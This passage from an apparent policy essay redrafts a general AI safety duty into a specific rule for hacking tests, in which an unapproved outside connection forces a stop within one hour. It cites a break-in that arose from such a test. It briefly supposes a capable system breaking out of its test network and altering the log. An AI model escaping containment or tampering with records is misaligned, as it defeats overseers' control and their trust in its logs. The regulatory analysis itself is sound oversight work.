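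These measures would still leave the supervisors' decisions secret. Each time they found a problem and chose not to act, they should have to record the reason, show it to an outside auditor at once and publish it after a fixed delay. Continuous supervision would then be better than relying on developers' own reports. If supervisors kept no such record, the regulator would still know much more, but the public could not tell whether it had used that knowledge.

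### One clause, redrafted

A legislature that wanted a general safety duty for AI might write:

> A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent serious harm.

No single rule could replace this sentence for every kind of harm. For hacking tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the legislature could add:

> This rule applies when a system in a hacking test connects to a computer outside the test network, unless the regulator approved that connection in advance. The developer must stop the test and disconnect the test network within one hour of the connection, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The developer must name a senior officer, who has no part in releasing the model, to decide whether the test may resume. The test may not resume until the officer has sent the regulator written reasons. The officer must report the connection to the regulator within 72 hours after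 it occurs. Within 30 days of the report, the regulator must publish the date of the connection, the developer's response and any decision to resume, with reasons. The regulator may withhold details that would help an attacker, but must say that it has done so.

To prove a breach of the new section, an authority would compare two times in a log instead of arguing about what a reasonable developer would have done. If the first unapproved connection came at 2:00 and the test was still running at 3:01, the developer broke the law. The hour starts at the connection because, if it started at discovery, developers would benefit from not looking for unapproved connections.

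This certainty costs money. If a developer runs 2,000 hacking tests a year, and in 2% of them a harmless program connects to the internet to look for an update, the developer would have to stop 40 tests. At $50,000 each, the stoppages would cost $2 million a year, although each one would also reveal a gap in the isolation.

Much still depends on judgement. A developer could avoid the section by describing a hacking test as ordinary software testing, so someone must decide what counts. The regulator must decide which outside connections to approve, and if it approves too many, the section will achieve little. The officer must give reasons for resuming, but these may be bad, and the regulator must then decide whether resuming was careless under the general duty. One hour is a guess, and an automated attack could do its damage in minutes. A capable system might also alter the log.

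The regulator would have to revise the trigger as systems changed, and that may be slow. According to the Transportation Research Board, American regulators must ordinarily amend a regulation even to adopt a newer version of an industry standard. For dangers that have no trigger yet, such as a model that gives good advice on making a weapon, the developer would still owe only reasonable care, and a court would have to decide what that meant.
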